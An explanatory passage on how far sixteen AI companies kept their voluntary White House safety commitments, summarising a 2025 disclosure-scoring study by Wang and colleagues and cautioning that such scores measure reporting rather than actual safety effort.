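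### How well companies kept earlier promises

Before the accord, in 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as to test models before release, protect them from theft and report their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping its commitments.

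The average score was a little over 50%. OpenAI came first with 83%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

The companies' scores varied widely, so signing the commitments did not identify which companies would keep them, or at least which would show that they had. A company that scored zero for security may still protect its models well against theft without disclosing its defences. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

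High scores need the same caution. Wang and colleagues measured what companies published about eight commitments. OpenAI's 20% pledge was not one of them, so the dispute over it did not keep OpenAI from coming first. A regulator that rewarded companies for such scores would get better reports, but would need a deep audit to find out whether it was also getting more safety effort.
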